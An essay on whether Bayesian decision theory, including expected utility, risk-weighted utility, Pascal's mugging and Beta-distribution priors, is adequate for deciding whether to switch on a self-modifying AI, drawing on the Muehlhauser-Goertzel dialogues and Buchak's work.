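# Is Bayesian decision theory adequate for deciding whether to switch on a self-modifying AI?

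## What is being decided, and what does Bayesian decision theory tell us to do?

Bayesian decision theory describes how to choose rationally when the outcome is uncertain. A person who follows it assigns a probability to every possibility and a value to every outcome, then takes the action with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. *Decision Theory*, an article on encyclopedia.com, traces the idea to Blaise Pascal and Daniel Bernoulli and names Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* as its fullest statement. The theory is easiest to apply to decisions such as pricing fire insurance, where there are records of thousands of earlier fires.

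Suppose a developer has built a self-modifying AI, meaning a system that can change its own design or build its successor, and can either switch it on or wait. Nobody has run such a system before, so there is no record of how often doing so ends well, and if it ends badly there may be no second try. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe the worry as an "intelligence explosion", in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. If the resulting system's aims were bad for people, they might have no way to stop it or undo what it did.

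Treating the decision as a single switch is a simplification, because developers train, test and release in stages and learn something at each one. But it keeps the part that people argue about, which is that at some point the developer has learned what she can learn safely, some doubt remains, and the next step may be irreversible.

### Credence, prior and Bayes' rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1, so someone with a credence of 0.02 in catastrophe thinks it is 2% likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. The first concerns credences at a single moment. If exactly one of a list of possibilities must be true, the credences in them must each be zero or more and must add up to 1. So a developer who has a credence of 0.02 in catastrophe, and thinks success is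 the only other possibility, must have a credence of 0.98 in success.

The other norm governs how credences change when a person learns a piece of evidence. They should reduce to zero their credence in every possibility the evidence rules out, then multiply the remaining credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1. This preserves the ratios between the remaining credences.

The credence that a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account is her prior. Bayes' rule puts the procedure into a formula. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

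P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence.

Suppose the developer's prior for catastrophe is 2% and she can run a safety test first. She thinks a safe system would pass 95% of the time and a dangerous one 40% of the time. The system passes. Out of 10,000 systems like hers, she would expect 200 to be dangerous, with 80 of those passing, and 9,800 to be safe, with 9,310 of those passing. Since 80 of the 9,390 systems that pass are dangerous, her credence in catastrophe falls from 2% to about 0.85%. If her prior had been 5%, the same pass would have left her at about 2.2%.

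These figures are only illustrations, and real ones would be hard to get. An insurer could look up the equivalents of the 40% and the 95%, but nobody has tested a large number of dangerous self-modifying systems and counted the passes, so here both numbers are as much a matter of judgement as the prior.

### Utility, expected utility and the switch-on example

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, by the lights of the person choosing. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

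EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The orthodox rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents it, is to prefer the option with the greatest expected utility.

For the developer, let success be worth +1, catastrophe −99 and waiting 0, and let p be her credence that switching on leads to catastrophe. Then

EU(switch on) = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−99) = 1 − 100p

EU(wait) = 0

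Switching on has the higher expected utility only if p is below 1%. This is the switch-on example in its basic form.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected utility of switching on | Option with the higher expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.9 | switch on |
| 0.5% | +0.5 | switch on |
| 1% | 0 | neither |
| 2% | −1 | wait |
| 10% | −9 | wait |

The safety test would therefore have changed the developer's choice. She should wait at her prior of 2%, but switch on the AI at her posterior of 0.85%. A colleague with a prior of 5% who saw the same test result and updated just as correctly would still want to wait.

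The values are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured them. If success gains G and catastrophe loses L, both relative to waiting, switching on has the higher expected value when p is below G / (G + L). If catastrophe is valued at −9, the threshold rises to 10%. Somebody who counts all future generations among the losses might value it at −999,999, which makes the threshold one in a million. Setting waiting at 0 is also a simplification, because it assumes that delay forgoes no benefits and carries no danger.

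The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature, so the −99 assigned to catastrophe has no meaning in isolation. Only the relative distances between outcomes are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to measure those distances. To place an intermediate outcome on the scale, we offer a person a choice between that outcome for certain and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. We adjust the chances in the lottery until she finds the two options equally good. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least and Bangkok somewhere between. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale.

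For the developer, the middle option is waiting. A value of −99 means that she would find waiting exactly as good as a lottery with a known 99% chance of success and a known 1% chance of catastrophe. The 1% threshold therefore comes from her own attitudes. The theory adds a consistency requirement that she treat her credence about the AI exactly as she would treat the known chance in that lottery.

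Bayesian decision theory doesn't specify what the credence should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theory a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. A developer with a credence of 0.1% and a developer with a credence of 10% can both follow it perfectly and make opposite decisions. Many Bayesians would also say that some priors are unreasonable, but they need a separate argument for that.

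### Risk and uncertainty

The demand to treat a credence like a known chance conflicts with a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight called a choice risky when the chooser knows the probabilities, either from a symmetry like that of a die or from a long record of similar cases, and uncertain when she has no such basis. Writers now use "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where, supposedly, nobody can assign a definite probability.

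Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, defines choices under risk a little more loosely, as those in which the decision-maker knows the relevant probabilities or at least finds it suitable to act as if she did. For choices under uncertainty, economists use subjective expected utility theory, which replaces the known probabilities with the decision-maker's own credences.

The switch-on decision looks like a clear case of uncertainty in Knight's sense. A Bayesian can agree and still think that this changes little. The developer has to either switch the AI on or leave it off, she is more confident of some outcomes than of others, and a credence measures that confidence whatever it is based on. If she has to choose now, a credence of 0.5% based on thousands of trials leads to the same choice as a credence of 0.5% based on a hunch, though the two differ in how far new evidence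 should move them. Somebody who sides with Knight finds it absurd that a hunch could justify a gamble with everybody's future on the same terms as thousands of trials.

### The exchange between Muehlhauser and Goertzel

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a correspondence from January to March 2012, is an early and unusually direct statement of the dispute as it applies to AI. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Ben Goertzel was chairman of an AGI company, Novamente, and was building an open-source AGI called OpenCog. Both thought AGI was likely within the century and was a potential existential risk. Muehlhauser suspected that their real disagreement was a more basic one about how to reason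 about the world.

Muehlhauser called his method "Technical Rationality". It combined the laws of logic, probability theory and decision theory with what cognitive science has found about how people break them. He regarded those laws as an ideal that finite beings can only approximate, since following them exactly would take unlimited computing power, and he claimed that some approximations are better than others. He thought science was better than faith and tradition because it comes closer to the ideal. To program an AI to model reality accurately, he said he would use computable approximations of Bayesian decision theory and of Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme for assigning priors that no real computer can run in full.

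Goertzel doubted the special status that Muehlhauser gave to Bayesian theory, though he accepted both reason and probability. OpenCog itself contained a probabilistic reasoning engine, which used sets of priors instead of the standard Bayesian's single prior. He argued that ordinary scientific reasoning had a splendid record and that "technical rationality" had almost none. He also thought that the mathematical arguments for probability rest on assumptions that no reasoner with limited computing power satisfies. In response to the point about approximation, he argued that no theorem identifies the best way to reason when computing power is extremely scarce, so believing that it must look like explicit probability theory is an act of faith.

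Muehlhauser and Goertzel do not fully answer each other here. The ideal may still be right without such a theorem, because people can sensibly use a standard they never reach, as carpenters do with straight lines. But the lack of a theorem weakens Muehlhauser's case, because he needs to show that a rough and partial imitation of the ideal beats other methods on hard problems. His evidence is his account of why science succeeded, which Goertzel called naive, and their exchange does not settle the question.

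Neither Muehlhauser nor Goertzel writes the choice to switch on an AGI as an expected-utility calculation, though they come close when they discuss what Goertzel called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of how to make it friendly to people is almost certain to kill them all. By Goertzel's account, people at the institute defended the claim by saying that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost surely not care about humans. When he answered that nobody proposes to build a random mind, they would fall back on saying that the risk is at least not zero, so it is better to be safe than sorry. Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for the idea that satisfied him, and said he planned to write one for whatever he still believed after working through it.

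In the switch-on example, the advice changes at p = 1%. "Almost certain" puts p near 1, but "not zero" means only that p is above 0, which doesn't tell the developer which side of the threshold she is on. Goertzel therefore had good reason to be annoyed by the retreat from the first claim to the second. But he also wrote that he would stop if somebody gave him a rational argument that his work was "most probably going to be destructive to humanity". Read literally, that is a threshold of one half, so he would carry on at a 10% chance of catastrophe, where the expected utility of switching on is −9. Expected utility gives a threshold of one half only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as success is good. It may be unfair to hold him to the wording, since it comes from a passage about how much it irritated him to hear that he was about to destroy the world.

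In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel thought that both sides were relying on strong intuitions and that their arguments supported much weaker conclusions. The institute's people felt that AGI would kill everyone, and he felt that a properly raised OpenCog would turn out benevolent, but he thought each side could argue only that its outcome was plausible.

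### Goertzel in 2015

Three years later, Goertzel returned to the subject at length in *Superintelligence* (2015), which reviews the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had led the founding of the Singularity Institute. Goertzel criticized how people use probability words when they talk about AI, but did not critique the foundations of probability. Bostrom had argued that a "wide range" of possible intelligent agents would pursue certain goals, such as acquiring resources. Goertzel asked whether that meant 90%, 10% or 0.01% of them, and said that nobody knew enough to give even a rough number.

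He went further and concluded from this that Bostrom and Yudkowsky must know they have no rational basis for estimating the odds that AGI will prove massively destructive. They both understand probability well, he wrote, and would publish numbers if they had such a basis. In his view, they write "probably" and "almost surely" because they have only intuition.

That inference is weak. People who hold a credence may decline to publish it for many reasons, including the fear that readers will mistake it for a measurement. And a subjective Bayesian, who counts any coherent prior as permissible, doesn't accept that a credence needs the kind of basis Goertzel had in mind. Goertzel also used the same vocabulary himself. He estimated that the odds of advanced AGI killing everyone are "not that high" and that the odds of AGI saving people from terrorists with other advanced technologies are "pretty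 high", though he added that debating such estimates is tricky when the scenarios are radically new.

The article's practical advice still relies on expected utility. Goertzel recommended a thoughtful version of the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", which protects the freedom to innovate. But the principle, as he quotes it, favours measures that are proportionate to "the probability and magnitude of impacts" and have a high expectation value, and nobody can apply that without estimating the probabilities. He also gave an expected-utility argument on Bostrom's behalf, that the impact of superintelligence might be so large that extreme measures are worth taking even if a bad outcome is not very probable. His closest approach to an answer was to claim that there is no rational basis for the odds. Yet his table of perspectives on AGI relies on odds of some kind. In one entry, a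 person with purely personal goals should advance quickly as long as personally important breakthroughs seem likelier than their own death or severe misfortune. As in 2012, this compares how likely the outcomes are without considering how good or bad they would be.

He concluded that people facing great uncertainty have to proceed "by intuition as much as by detailed argumentation". He said that he could not prove that pursuing AGI would do more good than harm, and that nobody could prove the opposite.

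### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Much of the misunderstanding in this debate comes from treating three questions as one. Is Bayesian decision theory the right ideal of rational choice? Can actual people apply it to a decision like this one, given what they know? Should institutions such as companies, regulators and governments act on the numbers it produces?

In the first part of his exchange with Muehlhauser, Goertzel himself distinguished the belief that rationality is the right way to solve problems in principle from the belief that explicitly using its tools works well in practice. He pointed out that a person could hold either belief without the other. Muehlhauser was entirely confident in rationality as an ideal and readily admitted that no machine could compute it. Conversely, an engineer with no opinion about the foundations of rational choice might still find that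 writing down a rough value for p makes her notice that "not zero" and "almost certain" are different claims.

The question about institutions comes from the end of the correspondence, where Muehlhauser and Goertzel discussed what it would take to halt AGI work. Goertzel observed that a democratic society requires very little confidence from people who want to try something and a great deal from people who want to stop them. A rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while a ban takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is a plausible description of what happens, but it doesn't establish whether the custom is a good one for the switch-on decision, where the loss of 99 would fall on people who never agreed to the attempt.

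An institution also has to consider whose utilities and credences it is using. Goertzel noted that whether a benevolent AGI arrived in 2030 or 2300 made a big difference to him personally, because he would probably be alive only for the first date, while the gap might matter little for humanity as a whole. A developer in that position could honestly put the value of waiting well below 0, and so accept a higher chance of catastrophe than the public would. Credences also differ. If one engineer puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5% and another at 5%, the expected utility of switching on is +0.5 for the first and −4 for the second. Under the theory, each should act on her own estimate, which doesn't help a regulator who has to give the company a single answer.

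## Why maximise expected utility in a decision that is made only once?

A familiar reason for maximising expected utility is that it gives the best results in the long run. The law of large numbers says that when a casino takes the same bet thousands of times, and one spin has no effect on the next, its average takings per spin will almost certainly be close to the expected value of a single spin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents a version of this argument from the mathematician William Feller, along with the objection that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, with different stakes each time, so it is unclear why averages over repeated gambles should matter to them.

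The switch-on decision fits the long-run argument even less well than marriage does. Suppose the developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.9%. The expected utility of switching on is then +0.1, so she should go ahead. Now suppose she tries to achieve the long-run average by launching 100 such systems, each with an independent 0.9% risk. The chance that all of them go well, for a total gain of 100, is 0.991 to the power of 100, or about 40%. Otherwise, a catastrophe ends the series. Even if it comes at the last launch, the 99 earlier successes only cancel the loss of 99. So in the other 60% of cases she ends up no better off than if she had never launched anything, and usually far worse off.

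A hundred launches are also far too few for her average payoff to settle near the expected gain of 0.1, because the payoff from one launch has a standard deviation of about 9.4. She would need roughly 9,000 launches before the typical error in her average was as small as the gain itself, and she has practically no chance of completing that many without a catastrophe. The expected utility of the series of 100 is still positive, at about +6.6, so a committed maximiser would start it, but she needs a reason other than the long-run average.

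The 60% figure assumes that the launches are independent, and they may not be. If her 0.9% expresses doubt about a design that all 100 systems share, they might all be safe or all be dangerous, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole series would stay at 0.9%. The long-run argument would still fail, because her average would approach +1 if the systems were safe and stop at −99 if they were dangerous, rather than converge on +0.1.

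### Preferences between single gambles

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an argument that doesn't depend on repeating the decision. They worked out what follows if a person's preferences between single lotteries with known chances satisfy a few conditions, or axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an article on rival theories, lists four axioms.

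| Axiom | What it requires | Who might reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, she prefers one or finds them equally good | People who think that some goods defy comparison, or that thin evidence supports only a range of probabilities |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Some of those who treat options that defy comparison as equally good |
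| Continuity | If success is better than waiting and waiting better than catastrophe, some lottery between success and catastrophe is exactly as good as waiting | People who think that no benefit justifies any risk of extinction |
| Independence | If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same | People who care about the worst case or the spread of a gamble as a whole |

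Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four ranks lotteries by expected utility, on some scale of utility. An example shows how the proof works. Suppose a launch might also end in a serious accident, which the developer finds exactly as bad as a coin toss between success and catastrophe. Her launch has a 98.5% chance of success, a 1% chance of the accident and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. By independence, replacing the accident with the coin toss makes the launch no better or worse. The launch then has a 99% chance of success and a 1% chance of catastrophe. She finds waiting exactly as good as that lottery, so by transitivity launching and waiting are equally good. On her scale the accident is worth −49, so the launch's expected utility is 0.985 × 1 − 0.01 × 49 − 0.005 × 99 = 0, the same as that of waiting.

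Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the chances are known, but the developer doesn't know hers. Leonard Savage removed that assumption by deriving credences from preferences. In his system, a person thinks one event more likely than another if she would rather have a prize depend on it. He proved that if her preferences satisfy his axioms, they rank acts by expected utility, using a utility scale and exactly one set of credences. His counterpart to independence is the "sure-thing principle". If two acts have the same result whenever an event doesn't happen, her choice between them should depend only on their results when it does.

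To get this result, Savage needed preferences over acts that nobody could perform, because he required every outcome to be available in every state of the world. R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected that there must then be an act that brings bliss to everybody even if a meteor has wiped out the human race. To find out whether the developer thinks catastrophe is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn, Savage would ask which event she would rather bet on for the same prize. But she might refuse to bet on catastrophe because she couldn't enjoy the prize afterwards, in which case we could infer nothing about her credence from her refusal.

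A theorem about preferences also needs further premises before it can establish what anyone should do. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article follows the philosopher Lyle Zynda in separating these premises from the theorem. The first premise is that rational preferences satisfy the axioms. The theorem then shows that a person with such preferences can be modelled as an expected-utility maximiser. The final premise is that anyone who fits the model really has those credences and really prefers the acts with higher expected utility. Zynda and others reject this final premise, because the same preferences also fit models in which the person's beliefs break the laws of probability and are combined with values by a different rule.

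This objection matters less to the developer than to a psychologist, because she wants advice, not a description of her mind. Her difficulty is that the theorem starts from preferences, and she is asking because she has no settled preference between launching and waiting. She can still use the theorem to construct that preference from easier ones, such as how she ranks waiting against a lottery with known chances. This is useful if she accepts independence and can make the easier comparisons honestly.

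### Dutch books and money pumps

Many defenders of the axioms argue that people who violate them can be made to lose money for certain. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in both a claim and its denial should be willing to pay 90 cents for a bet on each that pays $1 if it wins. She spends $1.80 and collects $1 whichever is true. A money pump guarantees a loss through trades instead. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge her a cent for each swap, and after three swaps she has what she started with but has lost three cents.

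More elaborate money pumps exist for completeness and independence, but nobody has found one for continuity. A developer who refuses any risk of extinction, however small, violates continuity. The nearest thing to a money pump against her is that she would pay the same penny to eliminate the risk whether it was one in a million or one in a trillion. This looks odd, but she gets something for her penny, and no trader can use her willingness to pay it to guarantee her a loss. So the threat of exploitation doesn't force her to accept a threshold at 1% or at any other level above zero.

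People who do violate the other axioms are also fairly unlikely to be exploited. A trader would have to know their preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to offer the right trades in the right order. Company boards that decide by majority vote can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every director's preferences are consistent, yet companies keep using such boards. Fraud, threats and better information are more common ways to take advantage of people, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. Nobody is likely to offer the developer a sequence of trades in catastrophes, and making her preferences consistent would leave her less time to check the system.

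A Bayesian can reply that the trader only serves to expose a fault. The person who pays 90 cents for each bet values the same dollar inconsistently, which is a mistake even if nobody profits from it. I find this convincing for credences that add up to 1.8.

It is weaker for independence, because a person who breaks that axiom may have a consistent reason, such as caring especially about the worst case.

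### Cox's theorem and limited computing power

The physicist Richard Cox argued for probability without mentioning bets or preferences. In *The Credence Assumption*, the machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani sets out three assumptions behind Cox's theorem. They are that a single real number measures how strongly a person believes each claim, that her belief in a claim's denial depends only on her belief in the claim, and that her belief in "P and Q" depends only on her belief in Q and her belief in P given Q. Any measure of belief that meets these conditions is a probability, possibly on a different scale. Joseph Halpern later found a counterexample to the original theorem, which mathematicians have dealt with by adding technical assumptions. Even then, Cox's theorem covers only belief, so it gives the developer a reason to have credences but not to maximise expected utility with them.

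In his debate with Muehlhauser about limited computing power, Goertzel mainly used the example of another of Cox's assumptions, that every route to a conclusion must lead to the same degree of belief in it. Suppose the developer adds up the ways her system could fail and gets a 0.3% chance of catastrophe, then compares the system with earlier software projects and gets 4%. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would have traced every connection between the two estimates and would have only one number, but real people often have two. Goertzel made the same complaint about Bruno de Finetti's Dutch book argument.

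Goertzel objected that no theorem supports Muehlhauser's appeal to approximation. Muehlhauser then restated his point more narrowly, as a claim about what is provably optimal given infinite computation, with some qualifications. Goertzel could accept that claim and still ask what a real team, with limited computation, should do.

One problem is that "approximating the ideal" can mean different things. Suppose the developer has a credence of 2% in catastrophe and 90% in success, with no third possibility. She can make these credences coherent by changing them to 10% and 90%, to 2% and 98%, or even to 0.1% and 99.9%. With the last pair, she would launch. The ideal reasoner is coherent and has also worked through all the evidence, so coherence alone doesn't necessarily bring the developer closer to a good decision.

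But the missing theorem doesn't support Goertzel's alternatives either, since nobody has proved that intuition or informal scientific judgement is the best use of scarce computing power. Limited computation makes p hard to estimate, but it hardly affects the calculation of 1 − 100p once the developer has a value for p. Goertzel's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise estimate of 0.85%, but a much weaker reason to reject the 1% threshold.

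### Refusing to assign a credence

Masrani rejects the first of Cox's assumptions, that a single number should represent each belief. He points out that no law of nature requires it, and he regards probability as a tool that works well in poker or statistics and badly elsewhere. He lists a dozen paradoxes that arise within the theory, in reply to defenders of credences who warn that abandoning them leads to paradox. He also thinks that even a perfect decision rule would be undesirable, because people would have no reason to think critically about its instructions. For important decisions, he recommends inventing new options and exposing them to as much criticism as possible.

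Masrani is right that Cox's theorem applies only to people who accept its assumptions. But he overstates his case in claiming that all Dutch book arguments fail without the assumption about credences. De Finetti's argument starts from the prices at which a person would bet, and Savage derived credences from preferences without assuming them. To reject Savage's conclusion, Masrani has to reject one of the axioms about preference, most naturally completeness.

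Masrani's advice about criticism is sensible, and a developer who follows it might find a better option than launching or waiting, such as a smaller trial. It works best, though, when people can notice a bad decision and reverse it. Masrani suggests asking how to design systems that are resilient to bad decisions, but that resilience fails when a decision causes an irreversible catastrophe. At some point the developer has to stop the criticism and decide whether the remaining doubts are small enough, which is close to the question p was meant to answer.

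### Risk-weighted expected utility

The economist Maurice Allais made the best-known case against independence in 1953. Given a choice between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million, most people choose the chance of $5 million. But given a choice between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most take the certain million. No utilities fit both choices. If u is the utility of each prize, the first choice requires 0.1u($5m) + 0.01u($0) to be greater than 0.11u($1m), and the second requires it to be smaller.

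Some defenders of expected utility reply that getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than simply getting nothing, because it comes with regret. If the outcomes are different, the choices don't contradict the theory. But with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, any behaviour would count as maximising expected utility, and the theory would rule nothing out.

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, thinks that the common choices are rational as they stand. A person has to decide how much she values each outcome and how likely it is, but in Buchak's view she also has to decide how far to accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better. Expected utility allows only one answer to that last question. For a gamble with two outcomes, Buchak starts with the utility of the worse one and adds the possible gain, multiplied by a weight that depends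 on its probability:

REU = u(worse) + r(probability of better) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Here REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility, and r is the person's risk function, which runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(x) = x², she gives less weight to gains she is not certain to get.

Buchak's *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) illustrates this with a choice between a risky start-up and a dull, stable job with a utility of 4. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser would narrowly prefer it. With the risk function r(x) = x², the start-up's value drops to 3.10, which makes the stable job clearly preferable.

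In the switch-on example, the same risk function gives launching a value of −99 + 100(1 − p)², which is positive only if p is below about 0.5%. This threshold is roughly half the previous one.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected utility of switching on | Risk-weighted value with r(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.9 | +0.80 |
| 0.5% | +0.5 | about 0 |
| 0.9% | +0.1 | −0.79 |
| 2% | −1 | −2.96 |

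A developer whose safety test has brought her credence down to 0.85% would launch if she maximised expected utility and wait if she used this risk function. The threshold would be about 0.33% with r(x) = x³, and about 2% with r(x) = √x, which suits a person who likes risk.

These comparisons hold the value of catastrophe at −99, which earlier meant that the developer found waiting exactly as good as a lottery with a 1% chance of catastrophe. But on Buchak's theory, that judgement reflects her attitude to risk as well as how bad she thinks catastrophe is. If she makes the same judgement and has r(x) = x², she values catastrophe at only about −49, and her threshold is still 1%. An expected-utility maximiser who values catastrophe at about −199 has a threshold of 0.5%. One decision to launch or wait therefore can't show which theory she follows.

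The theories differ when she faces several choices. Under expected utility, with catastrophe at −99, cutting the risk by one percentage point is always worth 1. With r(x) = x², the same cut is worth about 2 if it lowers the risk from 1% to zero, and about 1 if it lowers the risk from 50% to 49%. Many people think that removing a danger completely is worth more than reducing a large one slightly, and Buchak's theory can represent that preference without changing how bad they think the danger is.

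The 2022 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article mentions another awkward consequence of her theory, which is that people who use it will sometimes refuse free information. Suppose the developer has r(x) = x² and a 2% credence in catastrophe, so she would wait. Somebody offers her a free safety test. She expects a pass half the time, which would lower her credence to 0.4%, and a fail half the time, which would raise it to 3.6%. If the system passes, she will launch, because launching will then have a value of +0.20. Before the test, though, the plan to launch only if the system passes has a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, a 49.8% chance of success and a 50% chance of waiting. Its value is −99 + 99 × 0.998² + 0.498², or about −0.15. This is worse than waiting without the test, so she would refuse the test. An expected-utility maximiser values the same plan at +0.3 and takes the test.

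She could avoid this by running the test and committing to wait whatever it showed, but then the test would be pointless. This is a serious drawback in a rule for safety decisions. Buchak considers the related objection that people who follow her theory expose themselves to sure losses, and argues that no argument for expected utility as the only rational rule succeeds. Philosophers are still developing the theory, for example in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026).

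Buchak's theory changes little here, even for somebody who accepts it. A fairly strong aversion to risk, r(x) = x², only halves the threshold. Two developers who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 10% differ by a factor of a hundred, and they still disagree about whether to launch if both are this averse to risk.

### Pascal's mugging

Expected utility has a different problem with tiny probabilities of enormous stakes. In the thought experiment Eliezer Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging", an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a huge reward. You think there is one chance in a quadrillion that he is telling the truth. But if he promises something more than a quadrillion times as valuable as the wallet, handing it over has the higher expected utility. If you hesitate, he can promise more.

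The same trick can push the switch-on decision either way. If catastrophe is valued at minus one quadrillion, the developer may launch only if its probability is below about one in a quadrillion, and no realistic test could bring it that low. If success is instead valued at 10²⁰ and catastrophe stays at −99, she should launch if the chance of success exceeds about one in a billion billion. The argument that the risk is "not zero", which annoyed Goertzel, can settle the decision by itself only when the stakes are this large.

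One reply, defended by the philosopher Vann McGee, is that utility has an upper and a lower limit. This blocks the mugger's argument, because beyond a certain point a larger promise adds almost nothing. If success can never be worth more than +1 and catastrophe never less than −99, raising the stakes can't by itself push the developer's threshold below 1%. The drawback is a strange indifference to scale near the limit. Suppose the badness of a disaster approaches 100, and each additional billion deaths closes half of the remaining gap. Eight billion deaths then score 99.6, and eighty billion score almost exactly 100. A person with these values would be indifferent between losing eight billion people for certain and a 99.6% chance of losing eighty billion. The developer also has to decide where the limits lie, and that choice helps to determine her threshold.

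Others would ignore very small probabilities. The idea goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, and the philosopher Bradley Monton is among those who defend it today. If the developer ignores any probability below one in 10,000, she treats a launch with a 0.009% risk of catastrophe as perfectly safe. Yet if 10,000 independent launches each carry that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 59%. Her decision also depends on how she divides up the possibilities. A 1% risk of catastrophe might consist of 200 separate failures with a probability of 0.005% each, and if she considers them one at a time, she will ignore them all. She can avoid this by adding the probabilities first, but then she needs a rule for which ones to add.

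The developer could also accept the conclusion and let tiny probabilities decide. This doesn't always mean paying the mugger, since the money might have a better chance of producing vast benefits elsewhere. But she would then have to compare the chance that launching leads to something astronomically good with the chance that waiting does. Both may be around one in a quadrillion, and she has no evidence about which is larger.

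Agreeing to maximise expected utility also doesn't guarantee an answer. In the Pasadena game, which Alan Hájek and Harris Nover invented, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Changing the order of the terms can make this series add up to any number, so if the payoffs are in utility, the game has no expected utility.

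Buchak's theory gives only partial protection against Pascal's mugger. With the risk function r(x) = x², a one in a quadrillion chance of a reward gets a weight of one in 10³⁰, so the mugger can still succeed, but only by promising a far larger reward. The same function roughly doubles the weight of a tiny chance of disaster, which makes threats more effective than they are under expected utility theory.

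Limiting utility seems the best of these replies for the switch-on decision, since it keeps every probability in the calculation and gives odd results mainly when comparing one enormous disaster with another. But the developer needs a reply only if her credence in catastrophe is extremely small. If it were 2%, she would delay switching on the AI for the same reason that people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing. Anybody who dismisses the danger of a self-modifying AI as a Pascal's mugging is therefore assuming that its probability is tiny, and needs evidence for that assumption.

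## Where can the probabilities come from when there is almost no data?

The developer can use expected utility to decide once she has a value for p, but she has to get that value from somewhere else. The obvious source is the record of earlier trials. Suppose two developers have watched ten trials of similar systems, and all ten went well. For simplicity, suppose also that the launch has the same chance of failing as each trial did, and that failure at the launch would be a catastrophe.

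Neither developer knows the failure rate, so each spreads her prior over the possible rates from 0 to 100%. Statisticians often use a family of priors called Beta distributions for this, because updating them takes only addition. A person with the prior Beta(a, b) reasons as though she had already seen a failures and b successes, and a and b can be fractions. If she then watches n trials and k of them fail, her credence that the next one will fail is

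(a + k) / (a + b + n)

One developer has a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate as equally likely. Her colleague, the optimist, has the prior Beta(0.1, 9.9). The optimist starts with a 1% credence in failure and thinks the true rate is about as likely as not to be below one in 10,000.

| Trials, all without failure | Chance of failure, flat prior | Chance of failure, optimist's prior |
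|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| 99 | 0.99% | 0.09% |
| 299 | 0.33% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.01% |

After ten trials, the developer with the flat prior calculates that switching the AI on has an expected utility of −7.3, so she waits. The optimist calculates +0.5 and launches. Both saw the same evidence and updated correctly, so they disagree only because their priors differ. The optimist started exactly at the 1% threshold, so one successful trial would have been enough for her to launch, while the developer with the flat prior needs 99.

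By 1,000 trials they would both launch. Bayesians often cite this sort of convergence when people complain that priors are arbitrary, but here it is only partial. The flat prior still gives a risk ten times as high, and that ratio will stay near ten however many trials they run, as long as nothing fails. For somebody who values catastrophe at −1,999, the threshold is 0.05%, which lies between the two estimates, so the choice of prior would still decide whether to launch. A failure would do more to bring them together. If one of the ten trials had failed, their credences would be 16.7% and 5.5%, and both would wait.

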